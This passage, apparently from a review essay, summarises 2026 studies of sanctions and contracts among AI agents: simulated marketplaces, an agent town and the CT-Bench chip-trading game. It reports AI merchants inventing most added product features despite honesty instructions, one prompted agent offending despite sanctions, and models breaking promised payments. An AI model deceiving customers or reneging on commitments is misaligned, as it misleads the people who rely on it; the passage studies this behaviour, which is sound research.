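A sanction can work only if the AI agent connects it with what it did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated online marketplace with 30 AI merchants. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Under pressure to outsell rivals, merchants invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, even when the prompt told them to be honest.

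The platform cannot check the features and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied customers file by mistake. When complaints exceed the level that an honest merchant would get, the platform lowers the merchant's star rating, which reduces sales. Honest merchants kept all their sales when the platform ignored complaints below that level, but only 89 percent when it did not.

Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market over six rounds, repeating each with 30 different sets of products.

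| Version | Do complaints lower the rating and sales? | Extra text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general invitation to reflect |
| C | Yes | A general invitation to reflect |
| D | Yes | A reminder to watch its rating and sales and reconsider whatever may have reduced them |

The reminder and the general text both appeared only after the merchant's rating had fallen. Merchants lied about as much in version C as in versions A and B, so the penalty had almost no effect by itself. In version D, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. These figures are for a reminder that stayed in the prompt once it had appeared. When the reminder disappeared as soon as the rating recovered, the merchants went back to lying. Telling the merchants in every round that lying lowers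 ratings and sales was much less effective, and about half of the features they added were still false.

Yang and colleagues report that merchants become honest even without a penalty for lying if the reminder appears in every round. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, in response to the penalty. The reminder may account for most of the change, with the penalty only determining when it appears. In a real marketplace, a penalty could still work by reducing sales, if the owner noticed and changed the merchant's instructions.

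A prompt can also lead an agent to keep offending despite sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of AI agents running on Grok models. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its prompt had instigated the offences, so the result is little evidence of how an AI agent without such a prompt would respond.

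### What enforcement adds to a promise

If AI agents respond unreliably to informal sanctions, enforced contracts might do better. Binding payments had the best average result in CoopEval. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a lone cheat pay the other player 2, the cheat ends up with 1 instead of 3, and each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced contracts with ordinary promises in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. A player can promise to give up chips for some of the other's later steps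 in return for the same favour, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They ran each board once under each set of rules, or five times for GPT-4.1. On average, players failed to honour 32 percent of their promises when payment fell due. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller Qwen model. In some of these cases, the player had run out of chips and could not pay.

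The players could also negotiate an enforced contract before the first move. In one version, a program recorded which squares each player would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in plain English, and a separate AI model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

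| Boards where each player needs the other | Both players reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 79% |
| Contract in plain English, enforced by an AI judge | 46% |

Across all boards, the programmed contract raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. But on boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68 percent and the stronger player gained nothing on average, so a stronger player that understood this would have little reason to sign. Each game stood alone, so a player that broke a promise lost no later trade. The results therefore compare enforcement with bare promises, not with a relational contract.

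The plain-English contracts did worse than no contract at all. Both they and the programmed contracts covered an average of 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed help with four, so they had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. With plain-English contracts, players proposed only 1.4 of these deals per game, compared with 3.0 under the programmed version, and accepted half as many. In 94 percent of refusals, their written reasoning cited the contract as a reason they did not need to trade. In Baker and colleagues' pay model, a good formal contract undermines promises because it makes a breach less costly. Here the players instead treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete and made too few promises to fill the gaps.
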